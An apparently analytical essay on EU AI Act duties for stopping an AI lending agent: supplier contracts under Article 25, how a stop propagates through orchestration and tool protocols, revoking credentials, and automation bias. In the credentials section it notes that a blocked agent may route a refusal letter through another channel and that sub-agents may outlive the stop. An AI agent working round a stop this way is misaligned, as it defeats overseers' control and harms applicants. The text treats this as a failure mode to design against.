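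Hacker and Holweg want oversight to shift towards the orchestration layer, because an agent that directs many others can spread an error further than a single agent can. They discuss a possible new category of "GPAI agents" for general-purpose agents that many companies build on. Whoever assembled such an agent would have duties similar to those of a model company, such as duties on the safe use of tools and the limits of autonomy.

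The main argument for the category is that it is more efficient for one company to address a shared risk at its source than to leave it to every customer. The category would also cover risks that come from the orchestration rather than the model. Hacker and Holweg object that the core of the risk typically originates in the model, which Chapter V already regulates. That objection is weaker for failures to stop than for most other risks, because whether an agent halts depends heavily on the orchestration layer. A new category would matter most for agents outside Annex III, such as one that installs security updates on millions of computers. In the lending case, the platform company is only a supplier to the software firm under the present Act, but the new category could give it duties of its own if its product were general enough to count as a base agent.

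## What suppliers of models and tools owe the provider

The software firm must ensure that the lending agent can be stopped, no matter who wrote its parts. But the agent's loop runs in the platform company's software, so the firm can stop it only if that software has a stop function. The firm also needs the record of tool calls to find out which letters went out before the agent stopped, and that record may be stored on the platform company's servers.

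Article 25 requires two kinds of company to cooperate with the provider. Paragraph 4 covers companies that supply parts of a high-risk system, and paragraph 2 covers a company that was the provider until another company took its place.

### The two duties after the Omnibus

Article 25(4) requires the provider and each supplier to specify in a written agreement the "necessary information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance" that will enable the provider to comply fully with the Act. They must base these terms on the generally acknowledged state of the art. For Annex III systems, the duty applies from 2 December 2027.

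Under Article 25(2), a replaced provider must cooperate closely with the new one and give it the necessary information, reasonably expected technical access and other assistance. Article 1(12) of the Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), rewrote parts of both paragraphs:

| | 2024 text | Text since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Supplied items, paragraph 4** | AI systems, tools, services, components, processes | The same, plus AI models |
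| **Help from a replaced provider, paragraph 2** | Described only in general terms | The same terms, plus technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access, including for testing |
| **Exception in paragraph 2** | No duty to hand over documentation | No duty to cooperate or to hand over documentation |

Adding AI models to paragraph 4 changes less than it seems to, because the 2024 wording already implied that a model can be a component. That wording, reproduced by activeMind.legal, exempted open-source "components, other than general-purpose AI models". The amendment mainly removes the argument that a model is not a component and that a company selling one therefore has no agreement to sign. None of the Omnibus's recitals explains either change.

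The new list in paragraph 2 is more useful. Suppose the bank connects its mail service to the agent and so becomes the provider. It needs to know, for instance, that the orchestration layer sometimes retries a failed step after a stop, and it needs a test environment where it can press the stop button while letters are going out. The software firm could previously have disputed whether "necessary information" covered these things. Now it has to disclose the failure mode and provide the test access, where relevant to the bank's compliance.

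The exception covers an initial provider that has clearly said its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. This can help the vendor of a general office assistant, but not the software firm, whose agent was high-risk from the start.

The exception is poorly drafted, though. Read literally, "this paragraph shall not apply" also cancels the sentence that releases the initial provider from its role, so a vendor would remain a provider because it had excluded lending. The rest of the exception refers only to cooperation and documentation, so the sensible reading is that the vendor is released and doesn't have to help. On that reading, a bank that uses such an assistant for credit decisions anyway has all the provider's duties and no right to assistance under paragraph 2.

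The bank might rely on paragraph 4 instead, since the vendor has supplied an AI system and that paragraph contains no such exception. But this reading would make the exception in paragraph 2 pointless, so a court would probably reject it, at least where the bank has simply repurposed the assistant.

### How much a provider can ask for

Schnurr (2026) gives the most detailed account of paragraph 4 in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, another CERRE paper, written shortly before the Omnibus became law. He argues that a supplier must answer a request only if the provider needs the information to meet a specific obligation. The supplier may decline broad or speculative requests, which could otherwise overwhelm a company with thousands of customers. At a minimum, the supplier must provide whatever the provider needs for compliance and cannot reasonably obtain itself.

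He also suggests that a provider should be able to ask more of a supplier whose part affects the system's risks more. By that measure, the platform company owes the software firm a lot, while the supplier of the interface's spell-checker owes it almost nothing.

Trade secrets also limit what suppliers owe, although the legal basis for this is weaker than one might expect. Article 25(5) protects intellectual property and confidential information under paragraphs 2 and 3, but doesn't mention paragraph 4. The protection for suppliers appears in *Recital 88*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, under which they should help the provider without compromising their own intellectual property or trade secrets.

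Schnurr proposes sorting information by sensitivity. A supplier could publish general facts about its product, share test results with the provider under a confidentiality agreement, and show highly sensitive material only to an authority or a trusted third party. He acknowledges that Article 25(4) provides no separate legal basis for withholding material from the provider in this way, because the supplier's duty is towards the provider. A contract could have a trusted third party check the material and report to the provider. Sending it to an authority instead would need official guidance on when that satisfies the duty.

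The paper lists what suppliers might share for risk management, data, logging, accuracy, monitoring after sale and incidents. It includes human oversight among the provisions that still need a similar list, so what suppliers owe the provider for the stop button has to be worked out from Article 25(4) itself.

### Terms for stopping an agent

The word "capabilities" matters most here, because if paragraph 4 covered only information, the platform company could comply by explaining that its software has no stop function.

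| Term | What the wording supports | What it leaves to bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| **Cancellation function** | A means of halting whatever only the supplier can halt | Price, exact speed, extra features |
| **Logs** | Access to records needed to find faults and establish what happened before a stop | Format, live copying, storage period |
| **Notice of model changes** | Notice of changes that may affect compliance | Number of days, the right to keep an old version |
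| **Notice of withdrawal** | Notice, for the same reason | Continued supply, a transition period |
| **Incident support** | Information and access needed for the provider's investigation | Response times, night cover, who pays |

The case for a **cancellation function** is strongest where the firm has no other way to get the same result. The firm can't halt a loop on the platform company's servers on its own, so it needs a cancellation function there. But it could hold refusal letters in its own queue until an officer releases them, which would make a recall function at the mail service unnecessary, though convenient.

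It is less clear whether a supplier must build a function it doesn't have. The text requires the parties to specify the necessary capabilities, without limiting these to existing ones. The reference to the state of the art also helps the firm if comparable platforms already offer cancellation. But Article 25 doesn't oblige the platform company to accept the firm as a customer. A firm that can't get the function will have to choose another platform, so it should check whether the function is available before it builds the agent.

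**Logs** are a known weak point. Schnurr notes that a provider that uses a component through an API, the interface through which one program calls another, typically has no access to the supplier's logs. He proposes that suppliers disclose whether such logs exist, and share relevant ones when the provider suspects a risk or needs them for monitoring. This arrangement may be too slow after a stop, when a loan officer needs to know within minutes which letters the agent has sent. The provider can reasonably argue that prompt access is necessary, because people can't take over from the agent without knowing where it halted. The contract also needs to set how long the supplier keeps the logs, since the Act's six-month minimum binds the provider and the deployer only for logs they control.

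The supplier has to tell the software firm about **model changes** without being asked, because the firm can't ask about an update it doesn't know about. Schnurr calls this an information "push", which covers relevant updates, patches and newly found limitations. The firm has a good claim to advance notice of important changes, since it may have to repeat tests or even the conformity assessment. But Article 25(4) doesn't set a notice period, and a right to stay on the old version is harder to derive from it. The firm could cite Article 15, which requires consistent performance throughout the system's life, but the model company could answer that the firm is free to switch models.

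Paragraph 4 concerns help with compliance and doesn't guarantee continued supply, so **withdrawal** is a separate risk. The model company may retire a model that the agent depends on, or suspend the firm's account over an unpaid bill or suspected misuse. Either step can halt the agent partway through a file without anyone at the bank pressing the stop button. If an applicant's refusal has been recorded but the letter hasn't been sent, the applicant is as badly off as if the bank had stopped the agent itself. The firm should bargain for a warning and enough time to close open files, but it should also design the agent to cope when it gets neither.

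**Incident support** depends entirely on the agreement. Article 73 requires the provider to report and investigate serious incidents, but Schnurr notes that it places no matching duty on other companies in the chain. A supplier has to help only as far as Article 25(4) requires. Schnurr proposes that suppliers pass on what they learn about incidents in other systems that use the same part. This could matter a good deal for stopping a system. If another customer has found that the platform's cancellation function fails under heavy load, the software firm needs to hear about it before the bank does.

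He also warns that voluntary cooperation may break down after an incident, when the provider needs it most, because the supplier may be worried about its own liability. He wants agreements to settle in advance what happens if a supplier can't or won't provide information, with official guidance and perhaps further mechanisms as a backstop. For the lending agent, the agreement could specify a named contact, a response time in hours, and the firm's right to retrieve its logs even while the two companies are in dispute.

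### Parts that come without an agreement

Article 25(4) exempts third parties that make tools, services, processes or components publicly available under a free and open-source licence. The exemption doesn't extend to general-purpose AI models. The exemption should still cover a small open-source model that only reads payslips, although the Omnibus now lists "AI model" separately from "components". Excluding general-purpose models would have been unnecessary if the exemption covered no models.

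The open-source exemption rarely makes a system harder to stop. A firm that runs open-source orchestration software on its own servers has the code and can add a stop function itself, but it has no supplier who is obliged to respond during an incident.

Read literally, paragraph 4 requires a company that publishes an open general-purpose model to conclude an agreement with every provider that uses it in a high-risk system, including those that downloaded it anonymously. Yet Article 53(2) exempts many of these companies from the duty to document their models for builders, as long as the model is sufficiently open and poses no systemic risk. This is odd, because a company could meet the documentation duty by publishing one document, while paragraph 4 requires contracts with providers it may not know.

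**Public tools** such as search engines are often free to use but rarely open source, so the exemption doesn't cover them. Read literally, paragraph 4 would require a written agreement with the operator of every such tool a high-risk agent uses. Schnurr considers this infeasible when an agent connects to a service only at run time, since the operator may not know that a high-risk system is calling the service. He recommends limiting the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider "concerning that system".

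Recital 88 gives this some support, because it describes parts "incorporated by the provider" into the system, which hardly fits a service the agent found by itself. The article is broader and covers whatever is "used or integrated". Schnurr's limit makes sense for search engines, but the words "concerning that system" could exclude too much. A model company typically sells access to all its customers on the same terms, which don't mention what each customer is building. If such a contract doesn't concern the lending agent, the duty doesn't apply to one of the agent's most important suppliers. Microsoft, one of the companies that gave the CERRE series support or input, sells access to models and would owe less under a narrow reading.

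As a safeguard, he adds that a supplier in such a relationship can't escape the duty if it knew of the high-risk use and had accepted it. The software firm should therefore tell the model company and the platform company in writing that it is building a system to assess consumers' creditworthiness, and keep their replies.

The firm's own duties remain the same when it cannot get an agreement with a tool's operator. It can probably still let the agent find and use read-only services at run time, because the agent can stop using them simply by making no further calls. But if a tool sends messages, makes payments or changes records, the firm may need the operator's help to find out what happened to an action that was under way when the agent was stopped. The lending agent should therefore use such tools only where the firm has an agreement with the operator.

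**Terms that forbid high-risk use** are often disputed because paragraph 4, unlike paragraph 2, doesn't let a supplier opt out. Schnurr thinks suppliers should be able to exclude high-risk use through clear terms, unless their conduct shows they accepted it, for example if they market the product for such uses. That policy is reasonable, but the current text doesn't contain it.

The software firm gains little by winning this argument. If the platform company's terms prohibit credit assessment, the firm breaches its contract by using the platform for it, and the platform company may be entitled to cut off access at any time. The firm therefore can't promise its customers an orderly stop, so it should obtain a written exception or use a different platform.

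### Suppliers further up the chain

The software firm might buy access to the model through the platform company and have no contract with the model company. Article 25(4) mentions only agreements between the provider and its suppliers, which suggests that the firm must approach the model company directly. Schnurr doubts this can work for agents that combine several models and data sources, because the provider may not know who all the suppliers are. He prefers a chain in which the firm has an agreement with the platform company, which obtains what it needs from the model company.

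The chain has the considerable advantage of following existing contracts. But paragraph 4 covers little of what the model company owes the platform company, so each link depends on what those two have negotiated. Delays can also add up. If the model company gives 60 days' notice before it retires a model and the platform company takes 45 days to pass this on, the software firm has 15 days to choose a replacement, test it and reassess the agent. The firm should ask for a fixed deadline for passing on notices, and for proof that the platform company has secured the same rights from the model company.

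### The missing model terms

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, may recommend voluntary model terms for these contracts. Neither such terms nor the Commission's planned guidelines on Article 25 appear to be public yet.

The legislators did not change the sentence on model contract terms, so it still lists "tools, services, components or processes" but not AI models. Since the duty now names AI models separately, someone could argue that the AI Office has no mandate to draft terms for them. The argument has little practical force because the terms are voluntary. It would still be a pity if the AI Office read its mandate this narrowly, because a small software firm has little chance of negotiating individual terms with a large AI model company.

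A different set of model clauses already exists for public buyers. Inside Privacy's *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses* reports that an updated version came out in March 2025, with separate templates for high-risk and other systems. A city that buys a benefits system could use the clauses in its contract with the provider, but they were not written for the provider's contracts with its suppliers. The high-risk template, the European Commission's *Procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025), carries a disclaimer that it is a working document and not an official position.

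### What model companies owe every builder

Article 53(1)(b), which has applied since August 2025, separately requires model companies to prepare documentation for companies that intend to build their model into an AI system, and to keep it up to date. As Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains, the documentation must be sufficient for those companies to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to comply with their own obligations under the Act. The duty doesn't depend on a written agreement or on whether the system is high-risk.

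Annex XII sets out the minimum content, which includes the tasks the model is meant for, the acceptable use policy, how the model interacts with outside software, the formats and maximum size of inputs and outputs, and the technical means needed to integrate it. The software firm can use this information to connect the model to the orchestration layer. But the list doesn't cover cancelling a request, access to logs or notice before a model is retired, so the firm still needs the agreement under Article 25(4) for those.

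The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025, puts the documentation duty into practice. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* commits signatories to maintaining model documentation. A builder that asks for relevant further information should get it within 14 days, subject to confidentiality, according to Kennedys' *Transparency, copyright, security*. That is soon enough for planning a product but far too slow when an agent is malfunctioning. Schnurr sees the Code's documentation template as a natural starting point for agreements under Article 25(4), but expects high-risk providers to need more, because the template covers models for every kind of use.

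The Code's passages on agents are in its Safety and Security chapter. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) limits that chapter to companies whose models pose systemic risk, which means a small number of the most advanced ones, and states that it is not relevant for AI systems. Under the passages listed in the Commission's FAQ on agents, these companies consider a model's autonomous capabilities and its use in agents when they manage systemic risk. The chapter also suggests, as a safety measure, developing techniques for safe ecosystems of agents, such as tools for monitoring incidents. This could eventually give builders better components, but it doesn't entitle the software firm to a cancellation function.

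## How a stop travels through the layers of an agent

When a loan officer presses the lending agent's stop button, the press at first reaches only the user interface. At that moment the model may be producing output, three sub-agents may be working through files, and the mail service may already have a letter. Bringing all of this to rest takes about eight steps:

1. The overseer gives the stop signal.
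2. The orchestration layer blocks new actions.
3. It cancels the model's current output.
4. It finds and stops sub-agents and scheduled jobs.
5. The software firm or the bank revokes the agent's credentials.
6. The orchestration layer waits for in-flight actions, cancels them or marks them as unknown.
7. Software or people complete, undo or take over the unfinished work.
8. The system records where everything stopped.

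### The signal and the block on new actions

The stop signal needs its own route to the orchestration layer. If it joins the queue for the agent's ordinary work, behind 65 applications that take a minute each, the agent will stop more than an hour late. The user interface can crash with the software it controls, so the bank needs a second way to send the signal, such as a command from another machine.

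The orchestration layer then has to refuse every further tool call. The simplest method is to check a stop flag immediately before each call. If the layer checks the flag only between applications, the agent will finish the current one first, including sending the letter. If the layer runs on ten servers and each refreshes its own copy of the flag once a minute, it can keep sending letters for up to a minute after the stop.

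In the lending example, the platform company runs the loop, so it is best placed to build this check. The software firm can add its own check by routing all tool calls through a server it controls. That server must block calls when it can't read the flag, or a network fault would disable the stop. No check can catch a call that passed it just before the signal arrived, and that call becomes an in-flight action.

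### The model's current output

Once the orchestration layer blocks tool calls, the model's output can't cause much harm, because other software has to act on it. The orchestration layer can also close its connection to the model company and discard any output it has already received. This can fail if the software treats the closed connection as a network error and repeats the request or sends it to a backup model.

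Some model companies also run tools themselves, such as web search or code execution, while they process a request. Those tool calls never pass through the software firm's check. The firm should switch these tools off, or at least treat each request that can use them as an in-flight action.

### Finding the sub-agents and scheduled jobs

To stop sub-agents, the orchestration layer needs a register of every one it has started. A sub-agent that runs as a separate process can outlive the process that started it. Scheduled jobs are harder to find. If the agent has arranged to retry sending a letter at two o'clock, a search for active processes at ten won't find that job. The stop has to clear the schedule too, and each job should check the flag when it starts.

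Some of an agent's work may run on other companies' systems. Many agents reach their tools through an open standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A client in the orchestration layer sends requests to the servers that offer the tools. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent give tasks to another, which may belong to a different company.

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lets a client list its tasks and filter them by status. Each page of the list holds at most 50 tasks unless the client asks for more, so if 80 tasks are running, a stop routine that reads only the first page would miss 30 of them.

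MCP no longer has an equivalent. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that the July 2026 revision removed the method for listing tasks, so the client must know the identifier of each task it wants to cancel. The Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* extension recommends that clients save these identifiers in durable storage. If the orchestration layer keeps them only in memory and crashes, a long-running task can continue with nobody able to cancel it through the protocol.

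### Whether a tool may ignore a cancellation

Both protocols allow a tool to ignore a cancellation. The Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) rules recommend, but do not require, that a server receiving one stop the work, free the resources and send no response. The server may ignore the cancellation if it doesn't recognise the request, has already finished it or can't cancel it.

The rule for longer tasks is looser still. The server must acknowledge the cancellation, but it is "not obligated to actually stop the work", and the task may run to completion. A2A likewise guarantees only an attempt to cancel. The client receives either the task's updated status or an error, for instance because the task is not cancelable.

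This freedom makes sense because a mail service can't recall a letter it has delivered, and a cancellation can arrive after the work is done. But a protocol can still require an accurate report of what happened, and MCP is weak on this point. Under MCP, the server should not respond to a cancelled request, and the client should ignore any response that arrives anyway. For longer tasks, the client may delete all its information about a task as soon as it sends the cancellation.

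These rules suit a search whose result nobody needs any more. But if the request was to send a refusal letter, following them discards the best evidence of whether the letter went out, and the bank needs that evidence to reach a safe state. The software firm can keep the evidence without breaking the protocol, because the rule on late responses is only a recommendation and the deletion is optional. However, when MCP runs over HTTP, the client cancels an ordinary request by closing the connection on which the response would arrive. For actions with outside effects, the firm should therefore usually wait for the result instead of cancelling, unless it can look up the result some other way.

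An MCP server must also treat a lost HTTP connection as a cancellation, so a network fault or a killed process can cancel requests that nobody meant to cancel.

Documentation for the Model Context Protocol's Ruby library describes another way a stop can fail. When the library cancels a request over HTTP, it sends a separate message, which can arrive before the request does. The server may then ignore the cancellation because it has no matching request yet, and carry out the request when it arrives. The library reports the request as cancelled either way. The July 2026 rules should remove this particular problem, since closing the request's own connection replaces the separate message, but older software may still have it for some time.

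Other interfaces give the client more certainty:

- Under the Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors with coding agents, the receiver may decline to cancel but must answer the original request in any case.
- Anduril's *CancelTask*, from the defence company's developer documentation, cancels a task immediately if no agent has received it yet. Otherwise the agent decides, and if it can't cancel the task, it must return a message explaining why.

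By contrast, according to Google Cloud's *Method* page for cancelling an agent's task, developers should expect no more updates, "if supported". When updates end, the agent may have stopped working, or it may still be working without sending them.

A supplier's claim to support cancellation is therefore weak evidence that a stop works. The software firm has to test each tool by cancelling calls at different moments and checking what the tool did.

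### When to revoke the credentials

Credentials are the keys and tokens an agent uses to log in to its tools. Revoking them can stop a sub-agent that the orchestration layer has lost track of, because the tool then rejects its calls. According to Nannini and colleagues, one cybersecurity challenge specific to agents is limiting their privileges through controls outside the generative model. Such controls also make an agent easier to stop, because the bank can withdraw its privileges whatever the model outputs next.

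Revocation works best if the agent has its own credentials. If it shares a login with the bank's accounting software, revoking the login stops both. Some tools accept a token until it expires without checking whether anyone has revoked it, so a revoked token with an hour left can work for another hour.

Revoking all logins first can make the stop worse. Nannini and colleagues describe how agents evaluate the results of their actions and may retry or change their approach. If the mail tool rejects the lending agent's login while the loop is still running, the agent might send the loan refusal through the bank's customer portal instead. The orchestration layer also needs a valid login to check and cancel tasks, because an A2A server lists only the tasks that the logged-in client is allowed to see.

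One solution is to give the agent two sets of credentials, one for taking actions and one for checking and cancelling them. The firm or the bank can revoke the first set as soon as the orchestration layer has blocked new calls, and the second once the actions already under way are settled. If an attacker may have stolen the credentials, it is better to revoke both sets at once, even if the stop is messier.

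### Waiting, undoing and handing over

Waiting for an in-flight action requires a time limit. MCP recommends one for every request, plus a maximum that applies even if the tool keeps reporting progress. When the limit passes, the orchestration layer should mark the result as unknown. Many programs instead record a failure and try again, which can produce a second letter. To prevent this, programs commonly attach a unique reference to each action, so that the tool acts only once even if it receives the same reference twice. This works only if the tool supports it.

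A stop can also leave work unfinished. Within one database, software can usually undo a half-finished change completely. It can't do this across a bank's records, a credit register and a mail service that run independently. Designers therefore use **compensating transactions**, new actions that counteract earlier ones. They define a counter-step for each step in advance, and if the process stops halfway, the software runs the counter-steps for the completed steps in reverse order.

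If the agent has entered a refusal in the bank's records, the counter-step might change the file's status to "under review". A letter would need a second letter to correct it, but by then the applicant may have given up on buying a flat. A query to a credit register can't always be undone either, because the register may keep a record of it.

Compensation is in tension with a stop because it requires the stopped agent to take further actions. The software firm can limit the risk by using fixed code for the counter-steps instead of letting the model choose them. An officer should approve any counter-step that reaches an applicant. If a counter-step fails, a person has to take over the file.

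Whether to complete or undo a step depends on why the officer stopped the agent. If the credit register is down for maintenance, it may be best to send the letter for a refusal that has already been recorded, so that the applicant learns of it. If the officer suspects that the refusals are wrong, sending the letter passes the error on to the applicant. The interface could ask for the reason after it has blocked new actions, so that the question doesn't delay the stop.

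### Holding one action while the rest continues

An overseer may need to stop only one action. Suppose an officer doubts the income figure the agent read from a payslip. The orchestration layer can pause credit scoring for that application while the agent continues to query the credit register, because the query doesn't depend on the income. Other applications also continue. Officers have less reason to hesitate when stepping in disrupts so little work.

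To do this, the orchestration layer needs a map of which steps use the results of which others. The map can miss connections. For example, if the agent misread the payslip because an update broke the payslip reader, applications that seem independent share the same fault. Holding one action is therefore suitable when the officer knows the problem is confined to it, but a full stop is safer when nobody knows the cause.

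### Recording where everything stopped

A useful record must begin before the stop. The orchestration layer should write down that it is about to send a letter, then send it, then write down the result. If the process dies between the two entries, the first entry shows which letter needs checking. Software that records only results would have no record of that letter. The record must also be stored outside the process that may die.

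The tool's own record may not last. Under the MCP extension for longer tasks, a server may mark a task as failed once its set lifetime has passed, and may later delete it. The specification's examples use lifetimes of one minute and one hour. An officer who checks a few hours later could find the task missing, or marked as failed even though the letter went out.

### Two hundred loan applications

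The numbers in this example are invented. The bank gives the lending agent a batch of 200 applications. The agent is a version that the software firm has tested for sending letters automatically. At ten o'clock an officer notices too many refusals and orders a stop. By then the agent has decided 120 applications and notified the applicants, 65 are waiting in the queue, and 15 are in progress, five with each of three sub-agents.

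Of the 15 in progress, ten have no recorded decision. Four have a refusal on the bank's records but no letter yet. For the last one, the agent has handed a letter to the mail service, which can't cancel the call and hasn't confirmed the result.

In a **plain process kill**, an engineer ends the orchestration layer's main process. Two sub-agents lose contact with it and stop. The third runs separately, so it finishes its five applications and sends all five letters. Four of those applications had no decision, and one had a recorded refusal.

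In an **orderly halt**, the orchestration layer blocks new tool calls and stops all three sub-agents. Fixed code changes the four recorded refusals to "under review". The mail service doesn't respond within two minutes, so the orchestration layer marks that letter's status as unknown.

| Applications | At the stop | After a plain kill | After an orderly halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decided and notified before the stop | 120 | 120 | 120 |
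| Decided and notified after the stop | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Refusal on record, no letter | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Started, no decision on record | 10 | 6 | 14 |
| Letter sent to the mail service, result unknown | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Not started | 65 | 65 | 65 |
| **Total** | **200** | **200** | **200** |

After the kill, five applicants have letters that the officer tried to prevent, and three have refusals they don't know about. The main process can no longer update its list, which still shows 15 applications in progress, so officers have to investigate all 15. After the orderly halt, they know the status of every application except one.

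A restart makes the difference larger, because if the bank restarts the killed agent from the old list, the agent processes all 15 applications again. Up to six applicants could then get a second letter, perhaps with a different decision. On platforms that restart crashed processes automatically, the 65 waiting applications would not stay in the queue for long.

Neither method corrects any wrongful refusals among the 120 decisions from before the stop.

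### When the model disappears

A stop can also begin outside the agent, without an overseer starting it. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to "abruptly disable" both models for all customers to comply. Its other models stayed available.

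Customers had very little time. Pulsetic's *Claude Status · History · Incident #4593* (2026), which copies Anthropic's status notice, gives the start of the suspension as 12:50 am on 13 June, about three and a half hours after the order if that time is in UTC. Buying access through another company didn't help. IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026) reproduces a notice in which the cloud company AWS says Anthropic asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions.

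Companies that had built on Fable 5 handled its loss differently. The incident record in GitLab's *Duo* (2026) shows that users of the software company's agent chat who selected the model got errors and had to choose another by hand. Pulsetic's *Notion Status · History · Incident #4596* (2026) shows that Notion, which makes workplace software, moved custom agents from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model. Cosmic, a content platform, reports in *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* that it automatically rerouted every affected agent to Opus 4.8 with no downtime. Customers who wanted Fable 5 afterwards had to switch back themselves. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

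These accounts cover failed requests and replacement models but not half-finished actions. If the lending agent lost its model in this way, only one of the eight steps, the end of the model's output, would happen by itself. The agent's credentials would still work, scheduled jobs would still start, and the four applicants with a recorded refusal would still be waiting for a letter. The orchestration layer might keep repeating failed requests all afternoon.

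But the orchestration layer would still be running, and it can carry out an orderly halt without the model. Ordinary code can block tool calls, stop sub-agents, check on letters and save the state. The software firm should therefore treat the loss of the model as a stop signal that starts the same procedure as the button. An agent that relies on the model to plan its shutdown can't halt this way.

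Automatic rerouting to another model is attractive for an ordinary office agent but riskier for a high-risk system. The replacement model might refuse different applicants, so the lending agent should halt by default and continue only on a model that the software firm has already assessed.

The June order may be followed by others like it. Lawfare described it as the first time export controls were enforced to control access to an AI model. Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that this order and the government's later influence over an OpenAI release amount to licensing, although an executive order of 2 June had disclaimed any licensing requirement. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's … AI Model Licensing System*, Conner (2026) adds that the government has not published its framework,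 so it is unclear which models the framework covers.

Whether or not "licensing" is the right word, a European software firm can't tell from published rules whether its model is at risk. A contract promising 60 days' notice is little help if a government gives the model company only a few hours' notice.

### Who can act and who has the duty

The Act doesn't list the steps for stopping an AI system. The duties in this table follow from Article 14, the logging rules and the deployer's duties in Article 26. "Can act" means that a company directly controls the software, accounts or staff that the step needs.

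| Step | Model company | Platform company | Software firm | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the signal | – | – | Duty | Can act, duty |
| Block new actions | – | Can act | Duty | – |
| Cancel the model's output | Can act | Can act | Duty | – |
| Stop sub-agents and scheduled jobs | – | Can act | Duty | – |
| Revoke credentials | – | – | Can act, duty | Can act |
| Settle in-flight actions | – | Can act | Duty | – |
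| Deal with unfinished work | – | – | Can act, duty | Can act, duty |
| Record the state | – | Can act | Duty | Duty |

In five of the eight steps, the software firm has the duty, but the platform company can act directly. The platform company owes only what its agreement with the firm requires. The firm can reduce its dependence on the platform company by routing tool calls through its own server and copying the logs as the agent runs.

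Wang (2026) argues in *Final Authority in AI Governance* that the final say over an important action should lie with the organisation that authorises it and bears the consequences. Wang warns that leaving this power with model companies would create "authority without consequence". By this argument, the bank should have the final say over the lending agent, and the Act requires that the bank's overseer be able to stop it. But the agent's loop runs on the platform company's servers, and the legal authority to order a stop doesn't give the bank control over that loop.

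The model company can end the agent's work at any moment by withdrawing the model, but it has no duty under Article 14 to leave the loan files in good order. The bank can also cut the agent off by revoking its access to the bank's records. Unless the instructions for use explain when to do this, the bank may do it too early and prevent the software from reversing the four refusals.

The table leaves out the operator of the mail service, the only company that might have been able to hold back the last letter. If its service can't cancel a letter, no other company can add that function. The software firm can only delay handing letters to the service, for example by holding each one for ten minutes in the firm's own queue, where the stop can still reach it.

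## Whether people can do the overseeing the Act expects

In the loan example, the agent had already decided 120 of the 200 applications when the officer ordered a stop. Better stop software would not have lowered that number, because the officer first had to notice that something was wrong. Article 14 relies on people to notice faults in a system that is usually right, and to keep doing so for as long as it is in use.

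### Automation bias

Article 14(4)(b) requires the provider to enable overseers "to remain aware" of automation bias, their tendency to over-rely on the system, particularly when the system gives people information or recommendations for their decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. Automation bias is also the only cognitive bias the Act names, and the legislative history barely explains why.

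Their main criticism is that the duty falls on the provider, when it should fall on the deployer, or at least on both. Psychologists link automation bias to the overseer's tiredness, character, training and workload, the complexity of the task, whether the overseer has to account for the outcome, and the design of the interface. The provider controls the interface and the instructions, but the deployer controls most of the other factors, and Article 14(4)(b) doesn't mention the deployer. The software firm can show each payslip beside the figure the agent extracted from it, but it can't prevent the bank from giving one officer 400 files a day.

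Laux and Ruschemeier would close this gap by reading Article 26(2) together with Article 14. The training and support that a deployer owes its overseers would then include making them aware of automation bias, as far as the deployer controls its causes. A court might hesitate to accept this reading, because the legislators put the term only in Article 14, which is addressed to providers. But rejecting it would help a bank little, since an officer with far too many files would still lack the "necessary support" that Article 26(2) requires.

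Making people aware of automation bias may also be the wrong aim. Laux and Ruschemeier reject treating the duty as a notification requirement, which a provider could meet by adding a sentence about the bias to the manual. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so they argue that the measures should make the bias less likely. Some of the most useful measures, such as a lighter workload, do this without making anybody more aware of the bias. A provider could also design the interface so that the officer has to enter the income shown on the payslip before seeing the agent's figure.

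Such measures can make overseers too distrustful. An overseer who constantly sees warnings about the agent may start to reject sound recommendations, which harms the bank and sometimes the applicant. The Act names only over-reliance, so it seems to treat excessive distrust as the less serious error.

The bias also matters outside Article 14. The exemption in Article 6(3) can cover a system that only supports a human assessment, even though the person may follow its output uncritically. In SCHUFA, a credit-scoring case under data protection law, the Court of Justice held that a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies decisively on it for the final decision. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a bank can comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR. If loan officers sign practically every refusal the agent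 drafts, the refusals may still count as automated decisions.

### An experiment with bankers and recruiters

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has tested oversight on people who do this kind of work. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023 for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

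Before that, 528 members of the public had played the applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes to simulate doing a job. To simulate repaying a loan, they received money that tripled in value and chose how much of it to give back. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI model. The "generic" kind used gender and nationality, and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans, while the "fair" kind used neither characteristic.

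Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair, with pay that depended on how one of the chosen applicants had performed. A group of 460 decided without AI, 474 received advice from a fair AI, and 477 received advice from a generic one. The results were awkward for anyone who relies on human oversight to prevent discrimination:

- **The advice had a weak effect.** Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.
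- **Participants did not distinguish good advice from bad.** They were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one.
- **The weak effect still changed who was chosen.** Participants without AI favoured women. The fair AI removed this preference, and the generic AI turned it into a preference for men. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

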